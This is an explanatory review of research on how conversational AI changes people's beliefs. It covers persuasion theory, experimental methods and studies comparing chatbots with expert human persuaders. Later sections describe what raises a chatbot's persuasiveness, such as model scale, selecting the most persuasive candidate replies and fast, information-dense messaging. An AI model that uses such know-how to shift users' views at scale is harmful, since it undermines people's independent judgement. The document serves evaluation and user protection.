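# How conversational AI influences beliefs, and who resists

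## What persuasion, group loyalty and resistance are

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language, turn by turn. People use it for advice, study, company and argument, and any of these can change their opinions. Anyone who evaluates such a system or has to protect its users therefore needs to know whether it changed people's beliefs, how it changed them, and which people it affected. Social psychologists have asked the same questions about human speakers since at least the 1920s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

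The software runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers also give the model further training, called post-training, to shape how it behaves. For instance, people or automated graders might compare candidate replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. A researcher who wants the chatbot to argue a case usually adds only a short written instruction. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that the model then follows learned patterns rather than rules that anyone wrote down. Each user's answers also alter the next reply, so no two people receive quite the same message.

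### Belief, attitude and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. An attitude is how favourably the person views something; *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines attitudes as general evaluations of oneself, other people, objects and issues. Behaviour is what the person does. The three do not always match. Someone may believe that a flu vaccine works and approve of vaccination, but never book an appointment. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020), a set of lecture slides, lists norms, habits and abilities alongside attitudes as drivers of behaviour, so a changed survey answer does not necessarily mean a changed vote or purchase.

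People can find an argument reasonable without being persuaded by it, so a user who tells a chatbot "good point" may not have changed their mind. In *A Persuadable Type*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions on climate policy and free trade, showed each of them an argument for the other side, had them rate how reasonable it was, and then asked for their opinions again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the argument, a little under half did not move, and 8 or 9% moved away from it. More conscientious respondents tended to rate the opposing argument as more reasonable but were also more likely to keep their opinion.

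Everyone in that study read a counterargument, so some of the change in opinion may have occurred only because people can answer the same question differently the second time. Experimenters account for this by adding a comparable group who do not have the persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the two groups.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

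Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication they are free to reject. A neighbour who compares the running costs of two cars and recommends the cheaper one is persuading. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, as when a car dealer invents a rival buyer to hurry a sale. Coercion uses threats or force. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who refuses to sign a petition will get signatures but may not change anyone's opinion.

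Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it includes deception. Petty and Cacioppo count any attitude change that results from exposure to a communication, which includes change brought about by lies. List Apart's *Persuasion*, an article for web designers, excludes coercion and deliberate trickery. This narrower definition suits anyone whose job is to protect users, but it makes the job harder, because opinion scores from before and after a conversation don't show whether the chatbot gave sound reasons or made them up. The evaluator also has to read the transcripts and check the claims.

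Researchers also disagree about the time span persuasion covers. Wardle and colleagues note that social psychologists usually measure persuasion as a short-term change in survey answers, while communication scholars also count later behaviour and lasting changes in belief or in where people look for information.

### Two routes to a changed mind

Dual-process theories hold that people change their minds mainly by weighing the arguments or by relying on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. The best-known version is the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. Petty and Cacioppo call weighing the arguments the central route and relying on cues the peripheral route, and treat the two as ends of a continuum. Where a person falls on it depends on motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and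 ability, such as whether they know enough and can concentrate. Petty and Cacioppo compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material. The other hasn't studied and reasons that "a" is seldom correct, which may still involve hard thought, though not about the subject.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports the classic test. In the experiment, 145 students listened to a recording in favour of compulsory final exams. Half the students learned that the exams might start the following year, and the other half that they might start in ten years, after all of them had left. The recording contained either strong or weak arguments, and the experimenters attributed it either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high-school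 class. The table gives the resulting attitudes on a standardised scale, where higher means more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exams would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

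Among students with something at stake, the quality of the arguments changed agreement by about 1.1 points on average, and the source changed it by about 0.1. Among the other students, the source changed agreement by about 0.7 points and argument quality by about 0.3. The number of arguments a student could recall had almost no relation to agreement, so quizzing users on what a chatbot told them is a poor way to measure what they now think.

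Liking works in much the same way as expertise. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, gave students an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then offered two or six arguments on an unrelated topic. Students who expected to discuss that topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, whether or not the administrator was likable. Those who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when he was likable, however many arguments he gave. Chaiken telephoned the students about ten days later and found some evidence that opinion change based on arguments lasts longer. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion*, claim more generally that attitudes formed by weighing arguments should last longer, stand up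 better to attack and predict behaviour better.

The two routes lead to different predictions about chatbots. If users weigh a chatbot's arguments, replacing good arguments with poor ones should make it less persuasive, and much of the change in belief should remain weeks later. If they rely on cues, a confident tone or a friendly manner should persuade them even when the arguments are poor, and the change should fade. An evaluator can vary the arguments and the presentation separately, then measure users' beliefs again later.

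The number of arguments complicates the test because it can itself be a cue, as Petty and colleagues objected to Chaiken's design. A listener may side with whoever has more to say without examining any of it. A chatbot that produces a long list of facts raises the same problem. Differences in how people see the source also complicate the test. According to Wardle and colleagues, one user may treat a reply as expert authority while another takes the same reply for scripted corporate messaging, so an evaluator should ask people what they think they are talking to before the conversation starts.

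### Bayes' rule

The two-route account treats argument and source largely as alternatives. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, combines them. It is easiest to use in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Writing the rule once for the claim and once for its opposite, and dividing the first by the second, gives:

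odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a source is right two times in three, whether the true answer is yes or no, it will assert a claim with probability 2/3 when the claim is true and 1/3 when it is false. The ratio is 2, so the assertion doubles the odds. A listener who began undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should end at 2 to 1, or 67%. One who began at 1 to 4 should end at 2 to 4, or 33%.

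A second source of the same quality doubles the odds again if it reached its view independently. If it merely repeats the first, it has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. A source that is right only half the time also has a ratio of 1, however fluent it is.

Evaluators can use the rule as a standard for judging whether people move towards a source in proportion to its reliability. People may not actually reason this way. *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) tested both accounts with 260 participants, who read short dialogues in which a man recommends a purchase to a woman. Participants judged his advice to be more effective when his argument was better and when he was more reliable, whether the woman had both expertise and a stake in the decision or neither. This favours the Bayesian account. But participants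 were judging how a fictional character would respond, not being persuaded themselves, so the experiment may have captured people's theories of persuasion better than persuasion itself.

### Other people's opinions and group loyalty

Other people also influence us, for two reasons that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in 1955. Informational influence is following others because their views seem to be evidence about what is true. OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* gives the example of walking with the crowd in an airport because it will probably lead to the baggage carousel. This kind of influence can still mislead a whole crowd through an information cascade, in which each person sensibly copies earlier choices and ignores their own knowledge. Normative influence is following others to fit in or avoid disapproval, as when a teenager takes up smoking because friends smoke. Informational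 influence usually changes what people privately think, while normative influence may change only what they say. UCF's *Social Psychology* describes experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which participants went along with obviously wrong answers that they did not privately accept.

Deutsch and Gerard also gave a way to tell the two apart. They predicted that normative influence would weaken when people think nobody can trace their judgement to them. If agreement drops once answers are anonymous, part of it probably came from normative influence.

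Attachment to a group is therefore different from acceptance of a claim. *Compliance and Conformity*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a person can keep to a group's standard without believing in it. A churchgoer may lose faith in a doctrine but stay for the friends and the choir, and an economist may accept a party's figures on trade but have no wish to join the party. Attachment and belief do influence each other. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022) describes how people adopt their group's attitudes as their own, and how they can lose standing among people they need if they abandon one. Exclusive commitment, which is loyalty to one group or idea that shuts out rivals and outside checks, goes further than either attachment or belief, and there are several competing theories of how people arrive at it. An evaluator who asks only whether someone believes a claim will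 miss it. Questions about whom the person still consults and what they would lose by leaving are better at detecting it.

### Forms of resistance

Resistance is whatever keeps a persuasive attempt from changing a belief, or restores the belief afterwards. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) distinguish the mere absence of change from motivated resistance, in which the person tries to keep the belief. A dull message, for example, can leave a belief unchanged without the person trying to resist. Researchers classify motivated resistance in various ways (*Let me think about it* (2023) considers eight strategies), but five forms of resistance recur in the reviews.

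Counterarguing means producing objections to a message while receiving it. People compare the message with what they already believe and, when they notice a mismatch, look for the flaw. Albarracín and Karan regard counterarguing as the main way people reduce their agreement with a message. Warning people that someone will try to persuade them encourages it, and so does inoculation, which gives people a weak form of a misleading argument together with its refutation. Reviews disagree on whether a warning works better when people have time to prepare. Fransen and colleagues report that it does, while Albarracín and Karan report that the time between the warning and the message makes no difference.

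Discounting the source takes less effort than rebutting each argument, because a listener who decides that the speaker is ignorant or biased can ignore the arguments. In Bayesian terms, the listener now puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. They think the speaker would be about as likely to make the claim if it were false as if it were true, so hearing it barely changes their belief.

People can also avoid the message by leaving, not paying attention, or choosing material that already agrees with them. The preference for material that agrees with them is moderate on average, but Albarracín and Karan describe a study in which people who trusted their ability to defend their views were less inclined to choose such articles and more likely to change their minds.

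Strong prior attitudes protect a belief because the reasons for it come to mind quickly and are consistent with each other. Certainty, knowledge of the subject and having thought the matter through also help. People can repeat their reasons to themselves without answering new arguments, or give less weight to inconvenient facts. Fransen and colleagues cite a study in which committed supporters of Bill Clinton, after learning of his affair with Monica Lewinsky, came to care less about honesty in a politician and more about intelligence. But some of what looks like stubbornness comes from a low starting probability, not defensiveness. A source that doubles the odds of a claim moves an undecided listener from 50% to 67%, and someone who starts at 1% to about 2%.

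Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that a message seems to threaten. It mixes anger with counterarguing, and it can push people in the opposite direction from what the speaker wanted. Forceful, controlling language provokes it. Contact with another person also tends to feel more threatening than text, according to Albarracín and Karan, so a chatbot might have some advantage over a person making the same case.

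All five can leave people's measured views unchanged, so it helps to ask them what they were thinking. Chaiken gave her students three minutes to write down their thoughts, and raters sorted these by whether they were about the message or the speaker and whether they were favourable. Unfavourable thoughts about the message suggest counterarguing, and those about the speaker suggest discounting the source.

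## Measuring how far one conversation moves a belief

Researchers test a chatbot's persuasiveness with randomized experiments, much like drug trials. They ask people for an opinion, randomly choose who has the persuasive conversation, and then ask everyone again. Several mistakes can make a chatbot look more or less persuasive than it is, but most of them leave signs in the data.

### Running the experiment

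The evaluator first has to choose an outcome to measure. A common choice is agreement with a specific policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the influence of one careless reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) averaged answers to three questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Asking people how convincing they found the message is a poorer choice, because such ratings may overstate persuasion, as Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*.

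Some researchers simplify the scale by counting only how many people support the policy. This method counts a move from 49 to 51 as a conversion but treats a move from 10 to 45 as no change. If many people start near the middle, the same conversations could shift the average by 5 points on the full scale and the share of supporters by 15 percentage points. Results from studies that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

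The evaluator then records everyone's opinion before the conversation. Skipping the control group is especially risky when participants begin with extreme opinions. Suppose the evaluator recruits only people who score below 30 on support for a carbon tax. Some are firm opponents, but others usually score around 40 and happened to answer low that day. Their scores will drift back up when they are asked again, even without a conversation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the data, it looks like persuasion that works best on the most extreme people. The evaluator can detect it with a control group, whose average will also rise.

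Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences. If people choose whether to talk to the chatbot, the curious and open-minded will probably end up in one group. The groups may then differ in age, party or opinion from the start, so evaluators should check for such differences before they look at the result. They also have to decide what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that everyone spent time typing to a partner. A blank page or an unrelated video is easier to set up, but then some of the effect might come from having any conversation at all.

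During the conversation, the persuader has to do the persuading. A chatbot may refuse to argue for one side, which researchers can see in the transcripts. A human persuader may secretly use a chatbot's answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent this.

Results can also be misleading if more people drop out of one group than the other. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, so the 500 people in its group would average 50, the same as the control group. If it is so pushy that 50 of its strongest opponents, who average 30, close the window, the remaining 450 average 52.2. The chatbot then appears to have moved beliefs by about two points, although it changed no one's mind. Researchers can look for this problem by comparing drop-out rates. In two of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people left conversations with human persuaders slightly more often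 than conversations with the AI, although overall drop-out never exceeded 5%.

The researchers used a method called Lee bounds to check how much unequal drop-out could have skewed the result. They removed the highest scorers from the group that kept more people until the drop-out rates matched, then recalculated the effect. They repeated this, removing the lowest scorers instead. The true effect for people who would have stayed whichever group they were in should lie between the two estimates, provided that the conversation doesn't make some people leave and others stay. The AI's lead over humans remained above zero at both bounds.

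Participants may have guessed the purpose of the study by the time they are asked about their belief again. Someone who has just read ten minutes of argument for a carbon tax can work out what result the researcher hopes for, and might report slightly more support to be helpful. This kind of change tends to appear in survey answers but not in actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving away money, and it tends to be gone by a later survey.

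Recontacting people after weeks or months can show whether a change in belief lasted. But the people who return may differ from those who don't, so an evaluator who compares the returners' later opinions with everyone's immediate opinions could mistake this difference for the change fading or persisting. Using only the returners for both measurements avoids this problem.

### Working out the effect

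Suppose 500 people talk to a persuasive chatbot and another 500 have a neutral chat. Afterwards the first group averages 58 on the 0–100 scale and the second averages 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 25 in each group.

The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of 25 gives an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the chatbot group will score higher than a random person from the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

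A fresh set of 1,000 people would give slightly different averages. The standard error estimates how much the 8-point difference would vary from one such experiment to the next:

25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.58

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it is 8 ± 3.1, or about 5 to 11 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it accounts only for chance, and would be just as narrow if the whole apparent effect came from opponents closing the window and leaving the study.

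Asking for people's opinions before the conversation makes the estimate more precise. If their first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the first answer accounts for much of the spread in the second. The remaining spread is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, which lowers the standard error to about 0.95 and narrows the interval to about 6 to 10.

Comparing two persuaders takes many more people than comparing one persuader with no persuasion, because the difference is usually smaller. To measure the difference between two persuaders to within one point either way, without using the answers participants gave before the conversation, an evaluator would need about 4,800 people per group. Researchers often save money by having each participant take part in several conversations. But three conversations with one person carry less information than three with different people, so the analysis has to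 allow for some participants being easier to persuade than others. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for such differences among both participants and individual persuaders.

### AI against expert humans

The four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 are the most demanding test so far of AI against skilled people. They cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. It released the results in June 2026 and revised them in November.

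In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten UK policies with either an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes. The AIs were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They were instructed to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in earlier UK experiments on more than 700 issues.

The human opponents ranged from amateurs to professionals. The researchers recruited 132 ordinary online workers for the first experiment. Beforehand, 1,154 workers had competed to change people's minds in a four-round tournament. The researchers invited about the top tenth, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Finally,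 the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The ordinary workers could win £10, and the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI moved people's beliefs further than any of the human groups did. The table gives each human group's average shift compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people.

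| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

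Between the first and second experiments, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The coached debaters' deficit in the table comes from the second experiment alone, so the last two rows are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Measured the same way, their deficit in the first experiment was 6.0 points, so the gap did narrow, but the evidence that coaching caused this is weak.

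Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. Normally it sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, the researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write messages about as long as the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available rather than from better arguments sentence for sentence. An evaluator should test a chatbot at the speed and message length its users will encounter, since a test with short, slow replies could miss much of the effect.

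Some features of the set-up favoured the AI. The human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation and could not type while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaigner might have paragraphs ready to paste. They were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend, a family doctor or someone speaking face to face might do better. Participants were not told whether their partner was human, but a partner who writes 300 words in under a second is easy to recognise as a machine.

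The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked by text to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

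The ratio is rough because it depends on a control group of only 341 people, and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct difference between the AI and the canvassers is better established, at 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). This difference also makes the attitude results hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researcher, although giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than a monthly direct debit.

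In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone again. About two-thirds of participants in the first three experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later.

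The AI's effect shrank by about 85%, but it did not fade faster than the humans' effect. Faster fading was plausible because Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that attitudes last if people form them by weighing arguments, and the AI's fast, lengthy messages may have left little time for that. A single conversation seems to have a small effect after most of a year, so anyone who quotes the 13-point figure should say that it applies to the minutes after the chat.

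### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a well-known politician are probably harder to change than opinions about a policy someone has barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In late summer 2024, they asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Each person then chatted for about six minutes with a bot that campaigned for one of the two.

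A bot that backed the participant's own candidate made little difference. A bot that backed the rival moved one candidate's supporters almost four points towards the rival and the other's about 2.3. A month later these effects on Americans were weaker but still present. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and with 2,118 people before Poland's election that year. In both countries the bots moved opposing voters by roughly 10 points. Americans may have moved less because almost everyone had already made up their mind about Trump.

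These are changes in how warmly people felt about a candidate, and Science News reports that they were seldom large enough to change how anyone planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They could have been on guard as a result, or they could have guessed which answer the researchers were looking for, so the measured changes could understate or overstate the AI's effect.

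Press coverage focused on comparing chatbots with advertising. Ynetnews reported in *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show* that the chatbots shifted voters' positions about four times as much as television advertisements. However, the advertising figure came from earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that an effect found in one study may not carry over to another, because people and settings differ. A fair comparison requires testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment.

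### Advertisements and rival models

Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment with 12,988 Americans in August 2025, testing whether they could be persuaded that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and some chatted with one of four AI models. The campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. These effects are much larger than the four points in the American voter study, but they include everyone who moved into support, however small the step. The campaign video is a more useful comparison, and the chatbots' effect was one and a half times as large.

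On the second topic, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved the affected people into the control group and took the video's effect from their own earlier experiment. The earlier participants were somewhat different, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new ones, which reduced the video's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment increased their lead over the video from 3.9 points to 7.7.

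Even where the video worked, it differed from the chatbot in both length and interactivity. A typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns and answered whatever the person said, while the video lasted a minute at most. The result can help a campaign choose between the two, but it does not show that an AI would persuade people better than a human who had the same seven turns.

In November 2025 the same researchers retested Grok 4 alongside three newer models, with 6,157 participants. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on one of the same two topics. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group.

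| Model | Both topics | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 12.0 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but neighbouring models could be in the wrong order. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, each has a standard error of 1.4 points. If two such estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2 points (1.4 × √2). Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 is about the size of the standard error and could easily be due to chance. All four models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors, and the method will stay useful for longer than the ranking.

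The chatbots had larger effects when they argued for the two policies than when they argued against them. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for them and 11.8 when it argued against them. The experiment can't show whether AI is better at arguing for left-wing positions, because people were randomly assigned to a model but not to a side. The side they heard depended on their own opinions, so the people who heard arguments in favour were all opponents, and opponents of these policies may have been easier to move.

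### Persuasion by telephone

If much of the AI's advantage in text comes from writing quickly, that advantage might shrink in speech, where listeners can take in only a limited number of words a minute. Early evidence was consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test with more than 3,800 Americans in which spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. The AI's effect had almost disappeared a week later.

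In a larger experiment on spoken persuasion, published in *PNAS* in 2026, Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues had an AI phone about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*). They first asked each person three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor, and combined the answers on each topic into one score. They sorted people by gender and party (Democrat, Republican or independent) before randomly assigning them, so that each group had a similar mix. Half the calls were about defence and half about aid.

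According to a Russian newspaper article, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices, male and female. The AI asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although it did not introduce itself as one on the phone.

On average, people moved towards the AI's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference. This result is strong because the AI had the same instructions whichever voice it used, a consistency that even trained actors would struggle to match. The average shift is harder to interpret. The paper describes it as a comparison of answers before and after the call. Because the AI always took the side opposite the person's, regression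 to the mean would also move people towards the AI's side, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from persuasion on its own.

The researchers' lab also published *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary that describes "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век reports the same finding more cautiously, as a small drop in an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. That caution is sensible because if an evaluator checks 20 subgroups with no real effect, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

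### Why an earlier review found no difference

In 2025 the best summary of the evidence was that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments up to May of that year that compared the two directly, and found seven that met their standards, with 17,422 participants in total. Some included more than one comparison, so there were 12 results. The researchers converted each result into standard deviations, as in the worked example, and calculated a weighted average. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 0.02 is half a point.

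Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average combines different situations and may not fit any one of them.

The age of the models in the review is one reason later experiments found different results. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Almost half of the participants came from an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others, who had found no significant difference between a Claude model and human campaign videos. When much the same team repeated the comparison with newer models in a very similar setting, the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. These two studies are about the closest the literature has to a test that changes only the model.

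The format matters too. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single written message, usually of fewer than 200 words, so the chatbot could not benefit from writing quickly or answer objections. The slowed-down AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar disadvantage, and it also tied with humans. However, those humans were elite debaters with hours of coaching, while most of the older studies used much weaker persuaders, so the newer models have probably improved in other ways as well.

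Tadepalli (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and credits the review with showing that the model, format and topic account for most of the variation. The review's evidence for this is weaker than Tadepalli suggests. When Hölbling and colleagues tested these features one at a time, none made a significant difference. When they tested them together, single messages did much worse than conversations, but the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The newer experiments, which varied the model or the speed of reply directly, are better evidence for the explanation.

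## Finding out what makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot may be persuasive because of the size of its model, its training, what it knows about the user, or its instructions on how to argue. Comparing two commercial products can't separate these causes, since the products differ in all of them. Researchers instead vary one feature at random and hold the rest fixed. For instance, they might toss a coin for each participant and give the chatbot that person's age and politics only if it lands heads. Any difference in average opinion between the two groups, beyond chance, then comes from the personal details.

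Researchers can test several features in one experiment by randomly assigning each one separately to participants. For example, some chatbots are given the participant's personal details. About half of those are also told to stress facts, as are about half of the rest. Researchers can then measure the effect of each feature and see whether the two work better together than on their own.

### The UK experiments on 707 issues

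*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

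The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000 participants. The paper's exact figure, 76,977, is the total across three experiments and counts people again each time they came back. The study involved 42,357 different people. Some returning participants had probably worked out what the researchers were after, but this should affect every version of the chatbot about equally, so it matters little for comparisons between versions.

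The participants were online workers, not a representative sample of the country, but weighting them to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the results. Overall, only 2–4% dropped out, but about 11% of the people who talked to the smallest model left before the final questions, compared with 3% of the control group. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analyses assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

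### Model size and further training

Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training, and estimated that ten times the compute adds 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The cleanest evidence comes from models that the researchers post-trained identically, so that only the initial training differed. Among these, each tenfold increase in compute added an estimated 1.83 points. The largest model had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases, so the expected gap between them is 1.83 × 3.7 = 6.8 points. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7, an actual gap of 7.5 points.

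Among commercial models, which each developer post-trains in its own way, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still matter for these models, but differences in post-training obscure its effect. Those differences can be large. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put them at the same size. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The researchers estimate that a developer would need more than 100 times the compute to gain 3.5 points from size alone. That figure is very rough, because it extends a straight line well beyond the data, and a curve fitted the identically trained models slightly better.

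The researchers then tested post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. They used two sizes of Llama, Meta's family of models that anyone can download and modify. One method, imitation, trained the model on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. The other, selection, left the model unchanged and used a second model to choose among its candidate replies. The table gives the effect of each combination in points.

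| Model | Neither | Imitation | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (large) | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Selection added 2.3 points on average and raised the small model's effect by 51%. Imitation added 0.3 points, which could be chance. For commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce candidate replies too similar for the choice to matter much.

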